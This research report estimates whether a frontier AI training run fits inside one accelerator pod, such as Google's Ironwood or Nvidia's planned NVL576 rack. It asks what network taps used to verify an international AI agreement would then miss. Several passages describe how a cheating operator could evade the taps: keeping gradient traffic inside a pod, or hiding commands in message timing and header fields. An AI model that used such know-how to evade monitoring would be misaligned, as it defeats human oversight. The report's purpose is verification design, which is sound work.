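# Whether frontier AI training fits in one accelerator pod, and how much monitors must then observe

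## Pods, clusters and the parties who would monitor them

Companies train large language models on thousands of accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). All the chips in a training run work on one model at once and continually exchange intermediate results. Very fast links join the chips within a pod, and a slower network, usually Ethernet or InfiniBand, joins the pods within a data centre. Researchers who study how states could check compliance with an agreement on AI have proposed putting network taps on some of these connections to copy or fingerprint the traffic.

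*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (last updated April 2026), a research note by Naci Cankaya with substantial contributions from Anjay Friedman and Mauricio Baker, argues that such taps are probably workable. But an operator can connect more than 9,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in one pod before having to link it to another. If taps sit only on the links between pods, Cankaya wrote, "an entire frontier training run could complete without crossing a tap". Monitors would then have to rely on traffic to storage and to the outside world.

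Cankaya repeats the claim twice in the appendices. In one place, Cankaya judged a pod of over 9,000 TPUs sufficient for the most demanding workloads, such as pretraining frontier models. In the other, Cankaya expected that a single NVL576, a rack Nvidia has planned, could pretrain a model of today's frontier class. The wording shifts between "an entire run" and "pretraining", which is only the first stage of a run. Cankaya gave no arithmetic for any of the three statements and did not specify the size of a frontier run, a deadline or the pod's rate of work.

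### From chip to campus

A server holds a few accelerators along with ordinary processors, and a rack is a cabinet of servers. *Pod* here means the largest group of accelerators connected by one maker's fastest chip-to-chip network. Engineers call this group a scale-up domain and its network the scale-up network. The slower network between pods is the scale-out network, and a cluster is all the pods at one site that it connects to work together. A campus is several data-centre buildings on one plot, and long-distance fibre can connect campuses into a multi-site system.

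Google and Nvidia define the boundaries of a pod very differently. The table compares Google's Ironwood generation, as described in Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* and SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, with the GB200 generation in the reference architecture of Nvidia (2025).

| Unit | Google, Ironwood | Nvidia, GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Server | 4 TPUs | 4 GPUs |
| Rack | 64 TPUs | 72 GPUs |
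| Pod (scale-up domain) | up to 9,216 TPUs in 144 racks | 72 GPUs in one rack |
| Scale-up network | ICI | NVLink |
| Network between pods | data-centre network | InfiniBand or Ethernet |

The makers' product names obscure this difference. Nvidia sells a "SuperPOD" that can grow to 128 racks and beyond. At 128 racks it holds 9,216 GPUs, the same number of chips as Google's largest pod. But those GPUs form 128 scale-up domains, and the traffic between any two domains runs over InfiniBand. Nvidia's *Data Center Architecture*, a guide for cloud providers, uses "POD" differently, to mean a building block of up to 1,152 GPUs, or 16 racks. A data centre may have up to 64 of these PODs.

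Nvidia also plans its clusters in scalable units, standard blocks larger than one scale-up domain. A scalable unit is eight GB200 racks or 32 B200 servers. The word "cluster" is also used inconsistently. SiliconANGLE (2025) used it for the 9,216-chip Ironwood configuration that Google Cloud sells as "a single scale-up pod".

Cankaya's note is also somewhat loose, often treating "pod/SU" (SU stands for scalable unit) as one level. Its worked example is a unit of 256 GPUs in 32 servers. NVLink joins only the eight GPUs inside each server, so a tap "between pods" in that example sits well above the edge of the scale-up domain.

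Saying that a training run fits in a single cluster could mean that it fits in one scale-up pod or that it fits on one site. Meta's Llama 3 405B shows how much these can differ. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture at Argonne National Laboratory, put that run at about 16,000 H100 GPUs for 54 days. With eight GPUs to a scale-up domain, the run spanned some 2,000 domains, and it would have done so even with every machine in one building.

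A training run too large for one pod sends traffic over scale-out links, where a monitor could record it with a tap. If the run is also too large for one site, traffic leaves the premises as well, and inspectors have a second site to visit.

### How a training run divides its work

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text and other data from a very large collection of examples. Later stages, such as training on human feedback or on problems with checkable answers, start from the pretrained model. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on fractional numbers, and they rate a chip by its peak FLOP per second. No run reaches that peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. The share that it does reach is its utilisation. What a group of chips can deliver is therefore

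training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

A thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, deliver about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP in ten days at 40% utilisation. The peak depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Google Cloud lists Ironwood as twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. A figure for a pod's capacity is therefore hard to interpret without the format, the utilisation and the time. Training also loses time to breakdowns. Foreman counted 419 failures in the Llama 3 run, or roughly one every three hours.

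One chip could not hold such a model in any case, so engineers have to split the model as well as the data. By Foreman's accounting, a model with one billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training sets) needs 16 gigabytes of memory during ordinary training: 4 for the weights, 4 for the gradients (the corrections to the weights), and 8 for the optimising algorithm's records. At that rate, a model with 405 billion parameters needs about 6,500 gigabytes, but an Ironwood chip has only about 200.

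In a small invented example, eight chips train a model with 8 billion parameters in 40 layers. A list of 4,096 numbers represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as it passes from layer to layer. Each training step covers one million tokens.

Under *data parallelism*, chips 1 to 4 hold one copy of the model and chips 5 to 8 hold another. Each copy processes 500,000 tokens. At the end of the step, the two copies average their gradients so that they stay identical.

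*Pipeline parallelism* then splits each copy of the model by depth. Chips 1 and 2 run layers 1 to 20 and pass their results to chips 3 and 4, which run layers 21 to 40. Corrections pass back from chips 3 and 4 to chips 1 and 2.

*Tensor parallelism* splits each layer across chips. Chips 1 and 2 each hold half of every weight matrix in their 20 layers. Each chip computes only a partial result, so the two must add their results together in every layer, during both the forward and backward passes.

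With two bytes to a number, and each message counted once, the traffic in one step comes to this:

| Division | Who exchanges | How often in a step | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | chips 1 and 2 | at least 40 times | at least 160 GB |
| Pipeline | chips 1–2 with chips 3–4 | one pass forward, one back | about 8 GB |
| Data | chip 1 with chip 5 | once, at the end | about 4 GB |

Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links because it moves the most data in this example and because a layer cannot start until the sum from the previous layer arrives. Foreman advises keeping it inside a server, running pipeline stages across servers, and treating plain data parallelism as adding almost no overhead. Training can also be divided by position in a long text (sequence parallelism), or by sub-network in models that send each token through only a few "experts" (expert parallelism). A sharded form of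 data parallelism saves memory by spreading the weights and gradients over the copies, but it adds traffic.

Operators cannot keep adding copies of the model indefinitely, even though this method demands the least of the network. Each copy enlarges the batch, which is the data processed in one training step. Foreman explained that doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps, up to a critical batch size. Beyond that size, the gain shrinks and training becomes less stable, so very large runs also need to divide the model.

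On GB200 hardware, an operator can keep tensor traffic inside a 72-GPU rack, but a run on thousands of GPUs has to send its gradients, and often its pipeline traffic, between racks over the scale-out network, where a tap can record them. In a TPU pod, all of this traffic can stay on the scale-up network, where a tap on the scale-out network would miss it. According to *Ironwood*, Google's announcement of the chip, the scale-up network supports synchronous communication across the full pod. SemiAnalysis describes models spread over thousands of these chips with tensor, expert and data parallelism and no pipeline stages. The operator has a strong reason to keep the traffic inside the pod, since each chip has 1,200 gigabytes per second there and only 12.5 on the data-centre network. SemiAnalysis adds that customers rent slices of a pod, not the whole, which would leave Google as the likeliest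 operator of a run that fills one.

### Provers, verifiers and the rules between them

In the literature on verification, the *prover* operates the chips and declares what they are doing, and the *verifier* is an outside party that checks the declaration. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the hardest case for both roles. The prover is a government that is working with all its domestic companies and intends to break the agreement in secret. The verifier is a rival government that would like to steal the prover's models. Because this verifier can't be trusted to read the prover's traffic, the taps in this design send out only hashes, which are short fingerprints that commit the prover to the data without revealing it. The verifier can later choose some of the hashes and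 require the prover to send the matching data into a secure facility for checking.

The evidence a verifier needs depends on the rule. A cap would forbid training runs above some number of FLOP, so the verifier must know how much compute a run used and that none went uncounted. A pause would forbid all large training runs, so evidence that one is under way would be enough to show a breach. Under a duty to report, the verifier compares what operators declared with what their machines did. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* outlines a version of that duty in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers check the notice before granting access. Cankaya's sample rules include reports during and after training, approval of each system before deployment (even inside the company that made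 it) and a list of forbidden uses.

Cankaya doubted that totals, such as the FLOP used to produce a model or the share of chips devoted to training, could expose covert development, and wanted evidence that identifies every computation. That seems right for a blacklist of uses, because a total doesn't show what was computed. Under a cap, however, the total itself is in dispute, and the difficulty is making sure it is complete.

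The working paper also uses a model of deterrence from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A prover who wants to cheat unnoticed will hold back when the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. The verifier then needs only random samples, because one bad sample is enough to expose the cheating. But this works only if the forbidden traffic crosses a link that the verifier samples. Otherwise the chance of detection is zero, and no penalty is large enough to deter the prover.

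### What a tap's position hides

Network engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world north-south, and traffic among the machines inside east-west. As Cankaya explained in the note on taps, north-south traffic must pass through every level of the building's network, while much east-west traffic stays at the lower levels. An east-west tap therefore captures only the traffic that reaches its level.

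If an operator secretly trained a model on 9,216 chips in GB200 racks, the chips would make up 16 scalable units. Taps between the units would catch the gradients passing among them but not the exchanges inside a unit. If the chips instead formed a single TPU pod, taps between pods would catch no gradients. A tap on the storage network could still record the training data going in and the saved copies of the model coming out, and a tap at the edge of the site could record the operator's commands and any attempt to send the finished model elsewhere. If the operator split the run between two sites, the gradients would also have to cross that edge.

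The note's warning is therefore narrower than it first sounds. Cankaya reasoned that if a verifier could capture and screen all north-south traffic perfectly, no other tap would be necessary, since the operator has to reach the chips from outside. But the screening might miss instructions that an operator hides in the timing of ordinary messages or in the spare fields of their headers. Cankaya called the capacity of such hidden channels the most important unknown in judging whether taps at the edge are enough.

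Later work has still moved towards monitoring at the cluster's edge. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposed taps on every information-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world, so the number of pods in the cluster does not affect where the taps go. Cankaya's working paper leaves the prover and verifier to negotiate the size of the monitored unit. A verifier who accepts a whole cluster as the unit has fewer wires to guard, but more computing power goes unobserved behind them.

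## Calculations: how much training one pod can do

A training run can finish inside one pod only if the pod can do the necessary arithmetic before the operator needs the model. The makers publish most of the figures needed to check this. For a whole pod, the formula for training compute becomes

pod capacity = peak speed of the pod × utilisation × time.

A pod's peak speed is usually given in exaFLOP/s (10¹⁸ FLOP per second) and a single chip's in petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵). Each figure applies to one number format. BF16 and FP16 numbers use 16 bits, FP8 numbers use 8, and FP4 numbers use 4. The shorter formats are faster but less precise.

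### Peak speeds and memory

The table's TPU figures come from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, a comparison of five generations of the company's training pods by Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues at Google (2026). The figures for Nvidia's GB200 rack and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 are second-hand, taken from the presets of a training simulator in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), but the simulator's values for the TPU v4 and v5p pods agree with Google's.

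The last two rows are machines that Nvidia has announced for its coming Rubin Ultra chip. We calculated their total compute and memory by multiplying the number of chips by the figures for one chip. *GTC 2026* (The Decoder, 2026) reports 100 petaFLOP/s in FP4 per chip, and *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* (Shilov) gives one terabyte of memory.

| Pod | Chips | Peak speed, exaFLOP/s | Memory, terabytes |
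|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 (2021) | 4,096 | 1.1 in BF16 | 131 |
| Google TPU v5p (2023) | 8,960 | 4.1 in BF16 | 851 |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | 9,216 | 21.3 in BF16, 42.5 in FP8 | 1,769 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 0.16 in FP16 | 14 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.23 in FP16 | 49 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra NVL144 (planned) | 144 | 14.4 in FP4 | 144 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra NVL576 (planned) | 576 | 57.6 in FP4 | 576 |

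(Jouppi and colleagues label their memory row in petabytes, but 9,216 chips with about 192 gigabytes each come to 1.77 petabytes, so the unit must be terabytes.)

An Ironwood chip and a GB200 chip are almost equally fast in 16-bit arithmetic, at 2.31 and 2.25 petaFLOP/s. Google's pod is about 131 times as fast as Nvidia's because it has 128 times as many chips. Between Google's last two generations, v5p and Ironwood, the speedup came mostly from the chips, which became five times as fast while the number per pod grew by only 3%.

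Google has since announced an eighth generation, which includes a training chip called the TPU 8t. A TPU 8t pod has 9,600 chips, 4% more than an Ironwood pod, so any large gain in pod capacity again has to come from improvements to the chip.

Advertised totals are easy to misread. Nvidia advertises 60 exaflops for its "Vera Rubin POD", well above Ironwood's 42.5. That is about 52 petaFLOP/s for each of the product's 1,152 GPUs, which suggests a 4-bit format. NVLink also connects these GPUs only in groups of 72, so the product is 16 separate scale-up domains.

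Some TPU pods hold only hundreds of chips. The simulator's presets include two Google models, the v5e and v6e, with 256 chips per pod. A v6e pod peaks at 0.24 exaFLOP/s, about 1% of an Ironwood pod's speed. Jouppi and colleagues describe that generation as focused on inference, which means running finished models.

### Ninety days at 40% utilisation

At 40% of 21.3 exaFLOP/s, an Ironwood pod performs 8.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that comes to 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

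Meta's published total for Llama 3.1 405B, the model whose training Foreman described, is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The next table applies the same formula to the other pods and to Meta's total. Its entries are this report's own calculations from peak speeds, not measurements of actual runs.

| Pod and format | Capacity in 90 days, FLOP | Time for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v4, BF16 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 years |
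| TPU v5p, BF16 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 267 days |
| Ironwood, BF16 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 52 days |
| Ironwood, FP8 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 26 days |
| GB200 NVL72, FP16 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 19 years |
| CloudMatrix 384, FP16 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 13 years |

Cankaya's claim about TPU pods would have been wrong for the v4 pod and doubtful for the v5p. With Ironwood it becomes plausible for a model of this size. An operator using Nvidia hardware would need 76 GB200 racks to finish the same run in 90 days, and the traffic between those racks would cross the scale-out network.

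Llama 3.1 is a 2024 model, however, and its training compute is low by the standards of the 2026 frontier. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy an Ironwood pod for 136 days in BF16, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take almost four years.

### Utilisation and number format

The 40% utilisation is an assumption, but it can be roughly checked against Meta's run. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that the cluster had 16,384 H100 GPUs during the 54 days in which Meta counted 419 interruptions. The simulator's presets put an H100 at 0.99 petaFLOP/s in FP16. At full speed, the cluster would have delivered 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in those 54 days, so Meta's total implies a utilisation of 50%, including time lost to interruptions. That seems high, so the 54 days probably covered only part of the training. At 40%, the whole run would have taken about 68 days.

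Capacity is proportional to utilisation. In BF16, an Ironwood pod delivers 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilisation and 8.3 × 10²⁵ at 50%.

Operators can raise utilisation by overlapping computation and communication. *A developer's guide to training with Ironwood TPUs* (Yu and Berry, 2026) recommends moving the exchanges between chips onto SparseCores, which are separate processors on the chip, so that the main cores can keep running the model. It also recommends special routines for models with many experts, where pieces of work of unequal length would otherwise leave hardware idle.

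Number format makes a larger difference. Ironwood is Google's first TPU whose matrix units can multiply 8-bit numbers natively. Yu and Berry wrote that using FP8 for weights, activations (the intermediate results passed between layers) and gradients can "theoretically double throughput" over BF16. They added that FP8 need not harm the model if the training recipe is configured correctly.

The doubling is best treated as an upper limit. It applies to the matrix units, which do most of the computation, but other steps in each layer, such as normalisation, run on a separate vector unit. A run that spends much of its time on those steps, or waiting for other chips, gains less. The table's figure of 26 days for a run the size of Llama 3.1 assumes that the run gets the full doubling and that utilisation stays at 40%.

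### Breakdowns and spare racks

The calculation so far also assumes that all 9,216 chips work all the time, which they will not. An Ironwood pod has 2,304 host computers, each controlling four TPUs. If each host were up 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, all the hosts would be up together only about a tenth of the time (own arithmetic), so a run that needed every chip would rarely make progress.

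To handle failures, Google treats each 64-chip rack, or cube, as a replaceable part. Optical circuit switches connect the cubes by steering light between fibres with tiny mirrors. When a chip or link fails, Google counts the whole cube as unhealthy, and the switches route around it and connect a spare cube from anywhere in the pod. Training software either reconfigures the job around the fault or resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state.

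*Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* (Vasudev and Pichika, 2026) reports that an operator can expect at least 130 of the 144 cubes, or 8,320 chips, to be healthy and connected for 95% of a month, and at least 125 cubes, or 8,000 chips, for 99% of it. The remaining cubes can still serve smaller jobs.

A run on 130 cubes has 90% of the pod's peak speed, which lowers the 90-day capacity in BF16 from 6.6 × 10²⁵ to 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. During the other 5% of the month, about 36 hours, the operator has to shrink the job or wait. If the job stopped for those hours, capacity would fall to about 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

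Training also loses time to recovering from errors and failures. Google engineers track this with goodput, the useful progress a run makes as a share of its normal training speed. Jouppi and colleagues reported a goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5, on v5p chips, and 97% on a similar measure for Gemini 1.0, on v4 chips and at a smaller scale. The 93% comes from a run over several pods in several data centres, so it may be too low for a run in one pod.

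At Meta's failure rate per chip, a group of 9,216 chips would have a failure every five and a half hours, or roughly 390 in 90 days. A goodput of 93% would allow about 23 minutes for each recovery. This is only an illustration, because TPUs and H100s may fail at different rates.

A chip with a marginal circuit can keep running but return wrong results without any error message and slowly spoil the model. This is called silent data corruption. Google added a self-test engine to Ironwood's matrix units to find such chips.

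With 130 cubes and a goodput of 93%, the pod delivers about 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and a run the size of Llama 3.1 takes about 61 days instead of 52. Breakdowns therefore slow training less than a fall in utilisation from 40% to 30% would.

### How long a run can last

An operator can get more training out of one pod by running it longer, but beyond some duration it is better to wait for a faster pod. *The Longest Training Run*, by the research group Epoch AI, analyzes this trade-off. A simple version of the analysis needs only one growth rate.

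Suppose that an operator wants the most capable model possible by a fixed date T and has to choose the hardware when the run starts, at time s. Pod speeds grow at a steady continuous rate g, so a pod bought at time s is faster by a factor of e^(gs). The work done by the deadline is proportional to

e^(gs) × (T − s).

A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. The product is greatest when the length of the run, T − s, equals 1/g.

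Peak BF16 speed grew by a factor of 5.2 from the v5p pod of 2023 to the Ironwood pod of 2025. That makes g about 0.82 per year and the best training length about 1.2 years, or between 14 and 15 months (own arithmetic). Better training methods would shorten this length, because a later start would benefit from them too. Scarce chips would lengthen it, because an operator may be unable to buy the new pod when it comes out.

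At 40% utilisation, an Ironwood pod can perform about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in BF16 or 6.5 × 10²⁶ in FP8 over 14 to 15 months, assuming no breakdowns. The table lists how long runs of different sizes would take.

| Size of run, FLOP | Days in BF16 | Days in FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 52 | 26 |
| 10²⁶ | 136 | 68 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 679 | 340 |
| 10²⁷ | about 1,360 | about 680 |

A commercial developer would be unlikely to do a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on one Ironwood pod in BF16, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be too slow in either format.

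The argument assumes that faster pods keep arriving. If an international agreement stopped the supply of new chips, g would fall to zero for the operators it bound, and they would gain nothing by waiting. Competition would then do little to limit how long a government trained in secret. It might accept a run of two years or more, which would be long enough for one pod to perform 10²⁷ FLOP in FP8.

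### Whether memory runs out first

A pod needs enough memory to hold the model, as well as enough speed to finish the run. At Foreman's 16 bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B would use less than 0.4% of an Ironwood pod's memory. A model with ten trillion parameters would need 160 terabytes, or 9%.

The pod's memory could hold a much larger model than the pod is fast enough to train properly. If activations took up no space, the full 1.77 petabytes would hold the weights, gradients and optimiser records of a model with some 110 trillion parameters. At six FLOP per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would train that model on about 100 billion tokens, or roughly one for every thousand parameters. By the same rule, Llama 3.1 405B had about 39 tokens for each parameter.

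Models with many experts need more memory relative to their computation, because every expert must be in memory but each token passes through only a few. Even so, Ironwood has plenty of memory to spare.

Memory matters far more in an Nvidia rack. The 13.8 terabytes in a GB200 NVL72 would be barely enough to hold the training state of a model with 860 billion parameters, with no space left for activations. The training state of Llama 3.1 405B would take up nearly half of that memory. A trillion-parameter model would need 16 terabytes, so it would not fit without memory-saving techniques, even if the operator accepted a longer training run.

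### Could one NVL576 rack pretrain a frontier model?

Nvidia has redesigned the NVL576, the machine in Cankaya's claim. When the company announced it in 2025, the NVL576 was a single rack of a new type called Kyber. According to heise's *Kyber Rack* (2026), 576 was the number of compute dies (pieces of silicon), with four in each of 144 chip packages. Nvidia wrote at the time that Kyber "connects 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs".

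In March 2026 Nvidia moved the name NVL576 from the single Kyber rack, now called the NVL144, to a system of eight racks with 72 packages each (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026, *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*). Copper links join the packages inside a rack, and optical links join the racks.

Cankaya's note, last updated in April 2026, still describes the NVL576 as a single rack. A footnote gives it about 150 terabytes of memory, which matches 144 packages with a terabyte each, so the claim seems to be about the Kyber rack.

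The next table gives training times for both machines at 40% utilisation. Only the FP4 speed, 100 petaFLOP/s per package, comes from a source. The other columns assume that doubling the bits per number halves the speed, as it does from FP8 to BF16 on Ironwood. If Rubin Ultra's speed falls by more than half from FP4 to FP8, the times in those columns are too short.

| Machine | FP4 | FP8 | 16-bit |
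|---|---|---|---|
| One Kyber rack, 144 packages: FLOP in 90 days | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Time for Llama 3.1 405B | 76 days | 153 days | 305 days |
| NVL576, eight racks, 576 packages: FLOP in 90 days | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Time for Llama 3.1 405B | 19 days | 38 days | 76 days |

One Kyber rack could repeat the largest Llama 3.1 run within 90 days only if the operator trained in 4-bit precision (FP4) throughout. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the rack about 200 days in FP4 and 400 in FP8. The claim holds comfortably only if "today's frontier class" means a model from 2024.

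The FP4 column may overstate training speed. For the ordinary Rubin chip, Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives 50 petaFLOP/s for inference in Nvidia's 4-bit format but 35 for training. If the 100 petaFLOP/s for Rubin Ultra is also an inference figure, and training is slower by the same ratio, the Kyber rack would need 109 days instead of 76.

The eight-rack NVL576 has enough speed. It has about two-thirds of Ironwood's capacity when both machines train in FP8, and about a third more than Ironwood's FP8 capacity if the operator can train in FP4. But Cankaya worried about secret work that stays on the copper wiring of a single rack, where taps are hardest to fit. In the NVL576, traffic between racks leaves the copper, though it stays inside the pod.

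Delivery is also uncertain. Nvidia has built a prototype from older GB200 hardware, according to The Decoder, but Patel and colleagues expected the NVL576 only in low volume for testing. In July 2026, James (2026) relayed an analysis by SemiAnalysis in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*. The analysts blamed the delay on problems with a circuit board in the middle of the rack and said Nvidia had dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. James concluded that Nvidia had no proven way to scale Rubin Ultra beyond its current type of rack, which holds 72 packages. One such rack would take 153 days to complete a training run the size of Llama 3.1's, even in FP4.

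Nvidia plans to join eight Kyber racks into a scale-up domain of 1,152 GPUs for Feynman, the generation after Rubin Ultra. Patel and colleagues thought that roadmap was highly likely to change. If Nvidia does build the system, the domain will have 16 times as many GPUs as GB200's, and the gap between the two makers' pods will matter much less to a monitor.

### From capacity to practice

Peak speeds and spare racks show that an operator could train a large model in one Ironwood pod, but Google's own documents give conflicting evidence on whether anyone does.

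*From silicon to softmax* (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025) describes pretraining as a job for a full superpod, Google's term for the 9,216-chip configuration, working "as a single, massive parallel processor". Vasudev and Pichika write that customers already use Ironwood for their most demanding training runs. Neither article names a model trained this way or gives its utilisation.

Jobs often seem to use less than a full pod. Jouppi and colleagues explained that the pod has 9,216 chips because that is enough for four jobs of 2,048 chips, a popular size, with 16 cubes left over as spares. Google also plans for jobs too large for one pod. Gupta and Krishnan described joining superpods over the data-centre network into systems of hundreds of thousands of chips, and Google Cloud describes a dedicated accelerator network for traffic between pods. The Gemini 2.5 run, which supplied the goodput figure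 above, used several pods.

A developer with several pods can train faster by using them together. One Ironwood pod would take 136 days to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in BF16, while four would take about 34 days if communication between them added no time. Months of delay matter to a company racing its competitors, but a prover who wants to keep gradients away from a tap may accept them. Ordinary commercial practice is therefore a poor guide to what a cheating prover would do.

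The calculation also treats every chip as equally useful to the model. But the operator has to divide the work over more than 8,000 chips without pushing the batch far beyond its critical size, which is easier with a larger model. A specification sheet cannot show what utilisation a given model would reach on the whole pod.

Cankaya's main statement was about an entire run, while these calculations apply to whatever share of the run the operator places in the pod. Gupta and Krishnan explained that reinforcement learning after pretraining needs two kinds of job at once, one to generate answers with the model and one to update its weights from the results. An operator can run both on separate slices of the same pod, but they draw on the same compute budget. If the later stages took as much compute as pretraining, 90 days in an Ironwood pod would leave about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining in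 BF16, slightly less than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

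## Records: how many pods and sites frontier models have used

Developers have published much less about their training runs than chip makers have about their pods. Some developers have given the number of chips they used, and Meta gave a total in FLOP. For most models since 2024, the only figures for training compute are estimates by outsiders. In every run below whose layout is public, the developer used more than one pod. For most of the runs with a published or estimated total, though, one Ironwood pod could have finished the training in three months.

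### Google's runs on TPU pods

Google trained language models across several pods well before Gemini. *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (2024), a literature review, describes two cases. For Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, Google divided the layers among four 1,024-chip pods. The pods had to exchange activations, the intermediate results of the layers, throughout each step, and a tap between the pods would have recorded them. For PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, Google used 3,072 chips in each of two TPU v4 pods. Each pod held complete copies of the model, and only data parallelism linked the two, so a tap between them would have recorded gradients.

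Google trained PaLM on 6,144 chips, more than the 4,096 in a full v4 pod. One pod could have trained the same model, but it would have taken one and a half times as long. An Ironwood pod's peak speed is almost 13 times that of all the chips Google used for PaLM (own arithmetic).

Even small models are trained across several pods when the pods are small. In *Gemma* (2024), Google described training a model with 7 billion parameters on 16 pods of 256 TPU v5e chips each, and one with 2 billion parameters on two such pods. The pods combined their gradients over the data-centre network, where a monitor could have placed a tap. The larger run used 4,096 chips, the same number as a single v4 pod, so the number of pods is a poor measure of a run's size unless the type of pod is also given.

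Gemini 1.0 Ultra was a much larger job. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google combined v4 pods in multiple data centres, with model parallelism inside each pod and data parallelism between pods. Training was synchronous, so all the pods had to finish a step and combine their gradients before the next step could take effect. The paper does not give the number of pods. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the run covered "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", but he would not say how many. DCD contrasted this with PaLM 2, which Google had trained in a single facility.

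*Gemini 2.5* (2025) similarly reports that the Gemini Team trained the models on the next hardware generation, TPU v5p, using synchronous data parallelism over "multiple 8960-chip pods" in multiple data centres. It does not give the number of pods or data centres, the duration or the total compute. Several data centres can be on one campus, so this description, unlike Kurian's, does not establish that the run used more than one site.

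The team's figures on hardware failures give a rough idea of the job's size. When a failure disabled one slice (a block of chips within a pod), training continued at about 97% of full speed while the slice recovered, so a slice may have been about 3% of the job. If each slice had 2,048 chips, a size that Jouppi and colleagues call popular, the job had about 68,000 chips, or seven to eight pods. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. At the failure rate per chip that Meta saw with Llama 3, two failures an hour would imply about 100,000 chips, or 11 pods.

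Both figures are guesses, because the slice size is an assumption and TPUs may fail more or less often than Nvidia's GPUs. If the figures are roughly right, the whole job had the peak speed of only about one and a half to two Ironwood pods.

### Runs on Nvidia hardware

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, which formed 2,048 scale-up domains of eight GPUs each, or 2,048 pods in the sense used here. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes the cluster as standing in one data-centre building, so the run used a single site. Meta had to use many pods because one would have taken about 380 years to do the same work at 40% utilisation.

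The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for export to China. In its technical report, DeepSeek described a single cluster in which NVLink joins the eight GPUs in each server and InfiniBand joins the servers, so the cluster had 256 NVLink domains. The model activates 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cluster's peak speed was less than a tenth of an Ironwood pod's.

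OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters. In a conversation quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that OpenAI needed more compute than it had used for GPT-4 and that "that compute was not available as part of one cluster". He did not say in that passage how many clusters there were or where they were. They may have shared a site, since engineers sometimes speak of separate clusters on one site.

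xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, named Colossus, its cluster in Memphis, when it announced Grok 3 and Grok 4. If all the training took place there, these are the largest known runs on a single site. The compute totals for both models come from outside estimates.

The table shows what the developers have disclosed. For Nvidia hardware, the number of pods follows from the eight GPUs in each scale-up domain.

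| Model | Chips | Pods | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | TPUs in 1,024-chip pods | 4 | unknown |
| PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4 | 2 | unknown |
| Gemma 7B | 4,096 TPU v5e | 16 | unknown |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | TPU v4, number undisclosed | several | several sites |
| Gemini 2.5 | TPU v5p, number undisclosed | several | several data centres |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100 | 2,048 | one building |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | 256 | one cluster |
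| GPT-4.5 | undisclosed | undisclosed | several clusters |

### Outside estimates of training compute

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The mid-2025 version lists 33 models and gives a compute figure for 25 of them. Where a developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, or the hardware and training time, Epoch calculates the compute from those. For many other models, it estimates compute from test scores. For each test, researchers fit a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute they know, and find the compute that matches the new model's score. They then take the median across all the tests.

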